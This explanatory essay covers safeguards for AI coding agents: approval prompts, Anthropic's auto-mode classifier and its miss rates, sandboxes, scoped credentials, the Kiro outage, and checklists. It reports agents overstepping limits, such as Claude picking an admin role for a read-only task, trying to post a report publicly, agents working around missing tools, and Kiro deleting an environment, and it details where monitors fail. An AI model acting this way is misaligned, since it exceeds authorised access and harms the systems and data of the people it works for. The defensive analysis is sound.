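Fatigue within the session cannot explain most of the failure, however, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have brought the habit with them, as *The Fog of Warnings* would predict. They may also have had little reason to care, because they were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more closely. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

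Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the 89% means little without a false alarm rate.

People did much better in an independent experiment under easier conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

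Yan's participants saw a plain description of each action, including the recipient or the price. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had no long run of harmless prompts to get used to. It was also debatable whether some of these actions were overreach. Among participants who were asked to approve each action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed a public post about the user's travel.

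Fewer prompts did not make these participants more vigilant. In a second group, a model approved the eight safest actions, and people blocked 53.9% of the overreach among the ten it referred to them. A third group could set rules in advance but chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about overreach, they approved it two-thirds of the time.

Asking for approval also doesn't guarantee a useful check, even when people make an effort. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised coding agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they were about as confident on tasks where they missed defects as on tasks where they found them.

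### A classifier in two stages

Anthropic replaced the tired approver with a model that doesn't tire. Anthropic's earlier article on auto mode explains how the classifier reaches a decision:

1. Tools that only read or search run without review, as do edits inside the project folder. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.
2. In the first stage, the classifier model gives a single yes-or-no answer without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the harness runs it.
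3. If the first stage flags the action, the model looks at the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. The harness blocks the action only if this second stage also flags it.

The second stage needs little extra computation to read its input because only the final instruction differs, so the system can reuse most of its earlier processing.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company.

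| | False alarms, ordinary use | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms that reached it, but also about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had correctly flagged. Unlike a second safeguard behind an interlock, it can let through an action that the first stage caught, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses.

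The classifier normally reads the user's messages and the tool calls, but Anthropic also tested it with more and with less. When the classifier also read the agent's own messages and the results of tool calls, it did worse on the overeager actions. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The 17% figure is imprecise because it corresponds to only about nine misses in 52, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. It omits overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to detect.

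Anthropic's August article adds two measurements made after the classifier was introduced. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the project. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. But a model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

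Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in default on every plan from version 2.1.283.

### Ten thousand actions, twenty of them dangerous

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions over several weeks, and 20 of them are dangerous. This proportion is invented, but the error rates in the table come from Anthropic's two articles. The human approver's rate is the testers' average of 13.6%.

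| Arrangement | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Prompts for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| User approves everything | About 17 | Not measured | 10,000 |
| First stage alone | About 1 | About 848 | Few, if the agent can find another route |
| Both stages | About 3 | About 40 | Few, if the agent can find another route |
| First stage, then the user | About 17 | Not measured | About 867 |

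The two stages together block about 57 actions, 40 of which are false alarms. This high share of false alarms is tolerable because the harness returns each refusal to the agent, which can often find another way to do the task. The user is notified only if refusals accumulate. A human reviewer who rejected harmless commands at the same rate would be far more disruptive, because each of the 10,000 prompts would interrupt someone.

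The last row shows a compromise in which a cautious filter flags suspicious actions and a person decides whether to allow them. This reduces the prompts by more than 90%, but about 17 dangerous actions still get through if the person is no more attentive than the testers were. To match the automated second stage, the person would have to catch nearly nine in ten of the dangerous actions that reached them.

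A very careful person could catch more dangerous actions than the classifier. If they caught 95% of them, they would miss only one, but reading the prompts at ten seconds each would take almost 28 hours.

The estimate of three misses is based on a sample of 52 actions, so the classifier could plausibly miss anywhere from two to six. It could miss many more if the agent's work differs from the work Anthropic sampled.

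### Independent tests on harder requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose limits were not, such as a request to clean up files that didn't say which ones. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

Part of the problem was that auto mode relied on version control to catch bad edits. An edit that is easy to see in version control can still have an effect elsewhere before anyone looks. More than a third of the actions were edits inside the project folder, which never reached the classifier. When the usual command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same result by editing the files that record a system's state. This happened most on clean-up tasks, where the miss rate was 92.9%.

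Even among the 160 actions that the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. If all 10,000 actions in the example came from requests like these, the classifier would miss 14 of the 20 dangerous ones and raise nearly 3,200 false alarms. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests and say that their results do not contradict Anthropic's. They also ran the test in spring 2026, before Anthropic announced its later improvements. But real instructions are often ambiguous, and Anthropic found in its own analysis that most of the misses involved ambiguity.

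Wu and colleagues included auto mode in their October comparison but used other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so they tested its design more than the product customers use. On 682 development tasks, 14.8% of runs ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. On the 102 tasks with a destructive tool hidden behind an ordinary command, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on Anthropic's August article, accepted that a classifier is better than constant prompts but noted that it still missed 11% of the planted commands. He also asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

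### Running the command before deciding

In the hidden-tool tasks, a reviewer who sees only the command cannot detect the danger, whether the reviewer is a person or a model. The command `make clean && make` normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project specifies what it deletes, and in one of Wu and colleagues' examples that includes the source code.

Their own system, Caper, lets the approver see the effects first:

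1. The harness saves a snapshot of the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the proposed command there, with network access switched off, and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It compiles a short report of what happened, such as changed files, attempts to connect to the internet and any reading of stored passwords.
4. A model compares the report with the user's request. If it approves, the harness keeps the changes. If it refuses, the harness restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

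Caper reduced harmful outcomes to 6.7% on the development tasks and 7.8% on the hidden-tool tasks. In one case, a command that should have been a routine update also dropped three tables, shrinking the database from 32 KB to 20 KB. Caper refused the command, and the agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

To measure false alarms, the researchers gave every hidden-tool task a harmless twin with the same request and command. Without the report, the approver model blocked 61.8% of the twins. With it, the approver blocked 1.0% and also let less harm through. When a model predicted the effects instead, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Seeing the actual effects let the approver distinguish the harmful tasks from their harmless twins.

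Caper combines confirmation with undo, since the approver judges a result that the harness can still reverse. It shares undo's main limit, which is that a snapshot cannot bring back anything that has left the isolated environment. Malicious code could also detect the trial run and wait for it to end. The researchers built the hidden-tool tasks themselves and did not test attackers who adapt to the system.

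The same idea can improve a prompt for a person. Databases can run a deletion provisionally, count the affected rows, and then keep or cancel the change. When asking for approval, the tool could tell the owner that the deletion would remove 9,400 orders, 9,100 of them not marked as tests, instead of showing only the `DELETE` command. An owner who expected to delete a few hundred test records would have a good chance of noticing the mistake.

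### Where a person should still decide

Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and wrote in its earlier article that auto mode does not replace careful human review there. But the tester experiment shows that putting a prompt on the screen does not produce careful review, so a company that follows this advice also has to protect the reviewer's attention.

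An agent can start by asking for approval rarely. The owner of the orders table might get one deletion request a month, stating the month it covers, the number of rows and how many are not marked as test data. For longer tasks, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) warns that the action itself may not show what the approver needs to know.

The software should also avoid treating approvals given out of fatigue as permanent permissions. Salerno and colleagues argue that a user who repeatedly approves the same kind of request may be tired rather than expressing a stable preference. They also suggest letting users reject a whole approach, so that the agent doesn't respond to a refused command by proposing a slightly different one.

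People can also supervise an agent by watching it and interrupting when they see trouble. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users let more actions run automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Supervisors may pay better attention this way than when answering approval prompts, provided the agent works slowly enough for them to step in.

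When people do have to approve many actions, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating them between tasks, sharing long jobs among several reviewers, and not letting anyone approve work they benefit from. It also recommends occasionally planting known errors and treating a missed one as a sign that the reviewer needs a break or retraining. A company could occasionally send the owner a deletion request for the wrong month, with the deletion disabled. It could then measure how often its own approver misses errors in requests involving data they care about.

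## Limiting what an agent is permitted to do

A confirmation gate leaves a dangerous action available and relies on an approver to refuse it. A company can instead withhold permission to delete data, so the database rejects any deletion the agent attempts. Hospitals took a similar approach to a drug that had repeatedly caused accidental deaths.

### Taking potassium chloride off the wards

Doctors give potassium to patients with low blood potassium, but concentrated potassium chloride can stop the heart if injected undiluted. *Keep close tabs on your KCl* (1998) put deaths from accidental injections in the United States at five to ten a year. Many of these injections began with a slip, as the ampoules often looked like those of salt solution or sterile water, which nurses use to flush lines and dissolve antibiotics.

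A clearer label works only if somebody reads it. In *Potassium, Epi Removed to Prevent Accidental Misuse*, Brauer and Rendell-Baker (1990) describe how, after such a death, their hospital withdrew the vials even from intensive care. It did so because they could find no situation on the ward or in the operating room that required the concentrate immediately, and the pharmacy could prepare intravenous drugs around the clock.

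In 2002 the National Patient Safety Agency told hospitals in England and Wales to restrict potassium chloride concentrate to critical care areas and lock it away by 31 October. Lankshear, Sheldon and colleagues inspected 207 clinical areas in 20 hospital trusts in the three months after that deadline (*Evaluation of the implementation of the alert*, 2005). They found the concentrate in 87 areas. Only five of these were not authorised to hold it, and only one of the five was a general ward. Only 30% of the junior doctors they interviewed knew about the alert, but that mattered less than it would for a written rule, because removing the ampoules from a ward stops doctors there from picking one up whether or not they know about the alert.

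The trusts had about six weeks' warning of the inspection, which recorded where the drug was but not how many patients it harmed. The evidence on harm is weaker. In *Glut of medication errors focuses pharmacists on event reporting*, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, claims that potassium chloride accidents fell substantially after its own 1998 alert, but its count depends on hospitals' reports. Health Care Logistics' *Asking These Questions Can Save a Life!* describes a later death, the first of its kind reported to ISMP, the medication safety institute, in 14 years. The hospital kept its vials only in the pharmacy, but during a resuscitation a pharmacist had one delivered to the patient's room, where someone injected it.

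The restriction also caused problems. None of the 20 British pharmacies was open all night, and some ward staff complained about the effort of getting the concentrate at night. One intensive care unit refused to sign the new register because it took too much time. Some of the risk moved to the stronger ready-made solutions that wards began using. One pharmacist told Lankshear and colleagues of a consultant who had injected one of these directly into a vein.

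Handling a hazard in one place can also spread a single error more widely. MDLinx's *A catastrophic drug mix-up exposes a medication safety question docs can't ignore* (2026) describes a Nashville hospital whose pharmacy reportedly filled syringes with potassium instead of a local anaesthetic, harming at least four patients. The hospital has not published a detailed explanation. A tool that performs deletions for every agent in a company carries a similar risk, because one fault in its code affects all of them.

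### Cooperative operators and uncooperative users

Computer security has its own tradition of keeping hazards out of reach. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for computers that many people share. Three of them apply directly to an agent's permissions:

- **Least privilege:** every program and every user works with only the permissions the job requires.
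- **Safe defaults:** the system refuses access unless a rule grants it.
- **Checking every access:** the system checks permission each time a program uses a file or record, and offers no route around the check.

Safe defaults matter because people make mistakes when they write rules. If an engineer forgets to grant a permission the agent needs, the task fails and someone reports it. If the engineer forgets to prohibit a dangerous command, everything appears to work until the agent runs that command.

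Mistake-proofing is designed for a cooperative operator, who wants the same outcome as the designer and stops when something doesn't fit. Access control also has to work against an uncooperative user, who will look for a route that the designer forgot to block. A partial safeguard can therefore prevent most accidents but do little against deliberate attempts. Suppose that 95% of the accidents that empty an orders table involve `DELETE`, 4% involve `TRUNCATE` and 1% involve restoring an old copy. Blocking `DELETE` prevents 95% of these accidents, but it offers almost no protection against someone determined to remove the rows, who will try `TRUNCATE` next.

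In general, if *p*ᵢ is the share of accidents that happen by route *i*, a safeguard leaves this fraction of them:

remaining accidents = sum of *p*ᵢ over the routes still open

A user who searches for a way around restrictions needs only one open route. An agent may or may not search in this way, so a company that can't predict its behaviour should assume that it will. Bhattarai and Vu's command gate does so by treating the model as an untrusted component that could output anything. Least privilege suits both kinds of behaviour because it also limits the damage from accidents, a benefit that Saltzer and Schroeder valued.

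### Read-only access, temporary credentials and sandboxes

Read-only access is the simplest limit. The agent's database account can read rows and do nothing else. The database checks permissions before making any change, so `DELETE`, `TRUNCATE` and `DROP` all fail without anyone having to block each command individually.

Letting an agent read data is also risky, because an agent that can see a customer's address can repeat it in an email. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeGen, which the Brazilian technology company Zup built for its developers. In its cautious mode, CodeGen asks for approval before editing a file or running a shell command but reads files without asking, since reading can't alter the developer's machine and constant prompts would be too disruptive. That reasoning doesn't address the risk that the agent will disclose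 what it reads.

Some tasks do require changes. For these, the company can issue a credential limited to one task and a short time:

1. The harness asks a credential service for access, naming the task, the database and the operation.
2. The service issues a token, which works like a temporary key, for that operation only.
3. The database checks the token with every request and rejects anything outside its scope.
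4. The token expires after, say, 15 minutes, whether or not the agent has finished.

An agent that deletes test orders once a month would hold permission to delete them for 15 minutes instead of the 720 hours in a 30-day month. The time limit doesn't prevent errors within those 15 minutes, so the scope of the permission matters just as much. The overly broad token at PocketOS would have been dangerous even if it had lasted only 15 minutes.

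An agent shouldn't choose the scope of its own permissions. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The company's automatic classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the request.

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent can use only certain files and network addresses. For example, the operating system may let the agent edit one project folder, read the installed programs and connect to two approved servers, while hiding or blocking everything else.

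Sandboxes come closest to checking every access. When an agent runs `python cleanup.py`, the harness receives one command, but the script may open hundreds of files. The operating system applies the sandbox's limits to each file and to any other programs the script starts. Network limits can also replace a difficult judgement about content with a simple check of the destination. In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier had to recognise this as a leak, while a sandbox that allowed only internal addresses would have refused the connection without evaluating the report.

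A sandbox does little to protect systems that its owner has given the agent access to from inside it. If the sandbox contains a password for the live database and a network route to the server, the agent can delete orders from the database as easily as it could without the sandbox.

### Permissions for deleting test orders

The company can now give the agent and the `delete_test_orders` tool separate accounts. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the main rules would look like this:

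```
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO agent;
GRANT SELECT, DELETE ON orders TO test_cleaner;

ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY read_rows ON orders FOR SELECT USING (true);
CREATE POLICY tests_only ON orders FOR DELETE
    TO test_cleaner USING (is_test = true);
```

The agent's own account can only read data. The tool logs in as `test_cleaner`, with a password that the agent never sees, and the last rule lets this account delete only rows marked as tests. Once the company turns on row-level security, the database blocks anything that no policy allows, so the software that takes customers' orders would need its own policies.

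These rules also protect against faults in the tool. If a programmer accidentally removed the condition `is_test = true` from the tool's code, the database would still skip every customer's order. The agent can rehearse with full access on a separate copy of the database.

| Error by the agent | Do these permissions prevent the harm? |
|---|---|
| It leaves the test condition out of a command | Yes, because its own account cannot delete anything |
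| It sends a deletion to the live database instead of the copy | Yes, for the same reason |
| It marks customers' voucher orders as tests | Yes, because it cannot change the `is_test` column |
| It asks the tool to delete August instead of September | No, because August's test rows carry the same mark |
| It forgets the backup | No, so the tool still needs its interlock |
| It acts without the owner's approval | Only if the tool gets its credential after the owner approves |

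The third row closes a gap that the narrow tool left open. The last three rows need information about the particular task, which a standing permission does not contain.

### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, followed changes made with the company's coding agent, Kiro. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing unnamed employees, and Amazon published a rebuttal on its blog the next day. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* describes the newspaper's version.

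| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | An engineer's role had the wrong access settings |
| Extent | A customer-facing system was down for 13 hours | A brief interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions |
| Cause | Kiro had the engineer's permissions, and nobody else had to approve the change | User error, which could have occurred with any tool or by hand |
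| Second incident | Another AI tool contributed to a second outage | No second event affected AWS |

Amazon later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in the company. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that the agent had deleted the environment.

Amazon's account and that of the Financial Times's sources differ more over blame than over access. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", while the sources said that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the person using them. Both accounts are consistent with the agent having more power than its task required.

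According to the Financial Times, the engineers did not need a second person's approval on this occasion, although they normally would have. Amazon lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added afterwards. On this evidence, the check did not apply, which casts doubt on the claim by Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon that Kiro "bypassed" the two-person approval required for production changes.

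Permissions that are reasonably safe for an engineer may not be safe for an agent. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage, but most engineers would hesitate to delete a production environment to solve a small problem. That hesitation is a safeguard in addition to the permissions, and an agent given the same role may not have it.

Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that this reference was removed before the meeting the document was prepared for. Neither statement includes an error rate per change, so they can't show whether agents are riskier than engineers with equal access.

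Amazon's defence that Kiro asks for authorisation by default is weaker, because users can configure which actions need it. A separate role with narrower permissions would have restricted the agent regardless of those settings. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that AWS previewed individual identities for agents in December 2026. These would make such roles easier to assign.

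### A limit on one tool when another has the same power

Zup's team found during development that blocking one tool achieved little if the agent could do the same thing with another. They had restricted direct file deletion, but the agent could still delete files through the shell. Pinto and colleagues concluded that a company has to set its safety policy for all of an agent's tools together.

The point is easy to state with sets. If tool *i* can perform the actions in set *A*ᵢ, an agent with *n* tools can perform every action in

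*A*₁ ∪ *A*₂ ∪ … ∪ *A*ₙ

Removing an action from one tool does not stop the agent from taking it if another tool still allows it. The agent may also be able to combine two tools to do something that neither can do alone, so a list of the actions each tool allows is only a minimum of what the agent can do.

Zup responded by letting teams disable the shell, block particular commands or require approval for each one, and by logging everything the shell ran. The paper is an experience report from one company and doesn't measure how many harmful actions these measures stopped. Like any list of prohibitions, a list of blocked commands also misses harmful actions that nobody thought to include. Where possible, engineers should enforce a limit at a point that all the tools share, such as the database account or the operating system, instead of repeating it in each tool.

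### Why people loosen the limits

Even a well-designed limit gives no protection once someone turns it off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a permission prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether.

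Many of these rules grant more than they appear to. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any script. A user who allows an interpreter may think they have approved one program, but this is the same error as restricting file deletion while leaving the shell open.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making its automatic classifier the default, and they don't show how much harm followed. Turning off the prompts may be sensible in a sandbox that contains nothing valuable but is much riskier on a laptop that holds production passwords, and the figures don't separate the two cases.

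Zup saw a similar drift and regarded it as healthy. Developers began by approving every edit and command, then moved to autonomous mode as their confidence grew. But a good record is weak evidence that rare accidents won't happen. If one action in 5,000 is dangerous, a developer who watches 1,000 actions has about an 82% chance of seeing no dangerous ones (0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82).

People disabled safeguards long before AI agents existed. A 2006 report by Germany's federation of accident insurers estimated that workers bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, some of them permanently. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel et al., 2008) identified 15 kinds of workaround in hospitals where nurses had to scan the patient's wristband and the drug before giving it. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on carts or doorframes and scanned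 those instead, so the scan no longer confirmed that the right patient was getting the drug.

The 31 causes of workarounds that Koppel and colleagues listed included smudged barcodes, missing wristbands, flat batteries and emergencies. In many of these cases, a nurse who followed the procedure could not have given the drug on time, so laziness is a poor explanation for much of the behavior. Retraining nurses would not fix faulty equipment, and a reminder about security won't help a developer whose agent asks permission to run the same harmless test 50 times a day.

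Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated the problem in another of their principles, psychological acceptability, which requires protection to be easy enough that people routinely use it correctly. A company can apply this by studying which prompts its developers suppress. If most concern work inside one project folder, a sandbox around that folder can remove the need for those prompts and still protect everything outside it.

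Some limits should remain harder to remove. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve a category of actions called "hard denies", such as sending company secrets to an outside address. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, so a request typed in passing can't override the limit.

### What the limits cost

An agent that can only read the orders table can find September's test records and write the command to remove them, but a person has to run it. An agent without internet access can't install a missing library or consult current documentation. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that their approval mode added delay and friction, though they did not measure either. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its business plans submit about 25% more sets of code changes, which gives a rough indication of how much restrictions reduce output.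 However, these users may have been more productive to begin with, and the comparison is with frequent prompts, not sandboxes or narrow credentials.

A company can estimate whether a particular limit is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance per task that the limit prevents an accident, *L* the time needed to repair the damage, *f* the share of legitimate tasks that the limit blocks, and *h* the time needed to grant an exception. Counting only staff time, the limit saves more than it costs if

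*p* × *L* > *f* × *h*

Suppose one task in 10,000 would destroy live orders, and repairing the damage would take 400 hours. A limit that prevents this saves an average of 2.4 minutes per task. If the limit also blocks one legitimate task in 20, and an administrator needs half an hour to grant access, it adds an average of 1.5 minutes per task and is still worth having. If the administrator takes two hours, the limit adds six minutes per task, and developers will have a strong reason to give the agent permanent access instead. The permissions are identical in both cases, so the easiest improvement may be a faster way to grant temporary exceptions.

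## Checklists for agents

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but they can't make it do something it has forgotten, such as backing up a table or checking that the right rows were deleted. Checklists are the usual remedy for this kind of lapse in people. The list prompts them for each step at a set point in the task, so they don't have to recall it.

### Two ways to use a cockpit checklist

Airlines had used checklists for decades when Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, reported that they could find almost no research on how to design one. They watched 42 crews on 72 flights, interviewed 15 pilots from seven US airlines and described two main methods:

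- **Read-then-do**, which they call a "do-list": one pilot reads out an item, and the other carries it out and announces the result before they go on to the next.
- **Do-then-confirm**, which they call "challenge-response": the crew sets up the aircraft from memory. One pilot then reads out the most important items, both check each one, and the other pilot states how it is set.

Do-then-confirm gives the crew two chances to get an item right, once from memory and once from the list. With read-then-do, the list is the only prompt, so if an interruption makes the crew skip an item, they may never notice. Most airlines preferred do-then-confirm or a mixture of the two.

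The crew loses the second chance if they also answer the list from memory, and Degani and Wiener often saw this. Some pilots recited the list without taking out the card. Others gave the right answer as soon as they heard the item, without looking at the control, or ran through several items in one batch.

Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots answer checklist items with the actual value, such as "altimeters 30.10", because it is too easy to say "set" without looking. But a pilot can also recite a value from memory. Before Delta flight 1141 took off from Dallas in 1988, one pilot called "flaps" and another gave the correct setting less than a second later. The flaps were still retracted, and the aircraft crashed. The FAA's *Facts of the Accident* lists 14 deaths.

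A checklist's length also affects how likely a crew is to miss something. Degani and Wiener cite estimates from nuclear power plants that operators omit about one item in 100 from a list they cannot tick off, and three in 1,000 from a list they can. One airline's checklists for engine start, taxi and take-off had 81 items in total. At those rates, and if omissions were independent, a crew would miss at least one item 56% of the time without ticks and 22% with them. For a list of 13 items, the figures would be 12% and 4%. However, the shorter list leaves more steps to memory, so its designer has to choose the items well.

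### Flight 255

On 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255 took off from Detroit without extending its flaps and slats, the movable wing panels that let an aircraft fly safely at low speed. It crashed within seconds, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the crew had failed to use the taxi checklist, the only one of the three pre-take-off lists that included the flaps.

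The FAA's account, *McDonnell Douglas DC-9*, describes how the crew failed to extend the flaps. The first officer would normally have extended them just after taxiing began. That evening he was copying down a weather broadcast and working out whether the aircraft was light enough for a newly assigned runway, while the captain missed a turn. By the time the first officer had finished, they had passed the part of the airport where he usually set the flaps. The captain had not called for the checklist either.

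A warning system should have alerted the crew to the omission with a horn and a recorded voice when they advanced the throttles, but it had no electrical power. Investigators traced the power loss to a circuit breaker but could not determine why it had cut the current. They could not rule out that someone had switched the breaker off to silence nuisance alarms, although the cockpit recorder had captured no such alarms in the previous half hour.

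Both pilots believed the flaps were set, and the NTSB reasoned that the lack of a warning strengthened that belief. When the stall warning sounded after take-off, they probably thought they had flown into dangerous winds. Nothing in the cockpit showed whether the warning system was silent because it had detected no fault or because it was not working.

An agent's harness can have the same flaw. If it runs a script to look for problems and counts empty output as a pass, it will also pass the item when the script crashes without printing anything. The harness should require a positive result, such as "backup found, 312 rows match", before it ticks an item.

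### Two successes and a disappointment in hospitals

*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) studied infections from central lines, the tubes doctors insert into large veins near the heart. Intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, adopted five practices, including hand washing and cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine. The units used a checklist to record whether staff followed the practices.

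The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use, and the median fell from 2.7 to zero. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated a reduction of about 66% after 16 to 18 months.

No one knows how much of this was due to the checklist. The units also trained their staff, put all the supplies on one cart, reviewed every day whether patients still needed their catheters and received regular reports on infections. Only 19% of the hospitals included chlorhexidine in their central-line kits at the start, and 84% stocked it six weeks after the researchers wrote to their chief executives. Except in an emergency, staff could also stop a colleague who skipped a step, which made the checklist partly an interlock. Pronovost and colleagues did not test these measures separately. They also had no control group, because every unit wanted to take part and choose its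 own starting date.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser et al., 2009) tested a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. Surgical teams went through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. The researchers compared patients treated before and after each hospital introduced the checklist.

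*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) made the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale. The province had begun requiring hospitals to publicly report their use of surgical checklists, and the researchers compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
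| Size | More than 7,600 patients | 101 hospitals, about 216,000 operations |
| Complications | 11% before, 7% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |

The fall in deaths in Ontario was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with anything from a reduction of about 20% to a slight increase, but not with a fall of nearly half, as in the eight hospitals.

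One explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without changing how they worked. The study relied on administrative records, which can show that a hospital had adopted a checklist but not whether a surgeon stopped to listen. This explanation is plausible because Degani and Wiener found pilots treating a legally required checklist as a formality.

The earlier study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no control hospitals, so other improvements may have contributed, and teams that know researchers are counting complications may take more care. Ontario's patients also had fewer complications and deaths to begin with, which left less room for improvement. Atul Gawande, the senior author of the eight-hospital study, said its results pointed to substantial gaps in teamwork and safety practices in both rich and poor countries (Harvard Gazette, *Surgical safety checklist drops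 deaths and complications by more than one third*, 2009). If so, a checklist would help most where those gaps were widest.

The three studies can't show how much each explanation contributes. But the Michigan programme, which had one of the largest effects, also did the most to ensure that staff carried out the steps.

### Three versions for an agent

An engineer can give an agent a checklist in three ways, which differ in who keeps the list and who decides that an item is complete.

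**A list in the instructions** is ordinary text, such as "Before deleting live data, confirm the backup and the owner's approval." It prevents lapses only while it remains in the context and the agent acts on it. Such reminders have some effect. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 simulated scenarios under two sets of instructions. Under one, the agent was trusted to work independently. Under the other, it was prohibited from acting outside normal operations and warned to consider the risks. Unsafe behaviour was less common with the warning in most categories of risk, but agents still behaved unsafely in 47.1% of all runs. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the warning or the statement of trust.

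The wording of checklist items may also matter. In Gamage's experiment with formatting rules, most of the models followed required steps for longer than they obeyed prohibitions, so a designer might write "state the backup's ID" instead of "never delete without a backup".

**A to-do list** is written by the agent and ticked off as it works, much like a read-then-do checklist. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) says Claude Code originally had a to-do list tool because the model needed help staying on track. Claude still forgot what it had to do, so the engineers added a reminder every five turns. The list restricted newer models, and the reminders made Claude stick to it even when the plan needed to change. Anthropic replaced the tool with one that lets the model alter and delete tasks. The article gives no measurements.

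An agent's to-do list is a poor place for safety steps because the agent can revise it. This flexibility is useful for steps such as "try a different library", but it also lets the agent delete "back up the table".

**An enforced list** is part of the harness, which does not let the agent proceed without evidence for each item. Only this version is an environment control. Degani and Wiener describe an equivalent on the Airbus A320, whose computers sense the state of the aircraft and clear an item from the screen once the crew has completed it. They cite a 1982 simulator experiment in which a computerised list of this type led to fewer errors than a paper one but took longer.

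The three versions affect lapses differently:

| Version | What it does about a forgotten step | What happens after a false tick |
|---|---|---|
| List in the instructions | Prompts the agent while the text is in its context | Nothing stops the next action |
| To-do list | Keeps the step in view if the agent wrote it down | The step disappears from the remaining work |
| Enforced list | Blocks progress until the step is complete | The item stays open if the harness can check it |

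### A test of a partly enforced list

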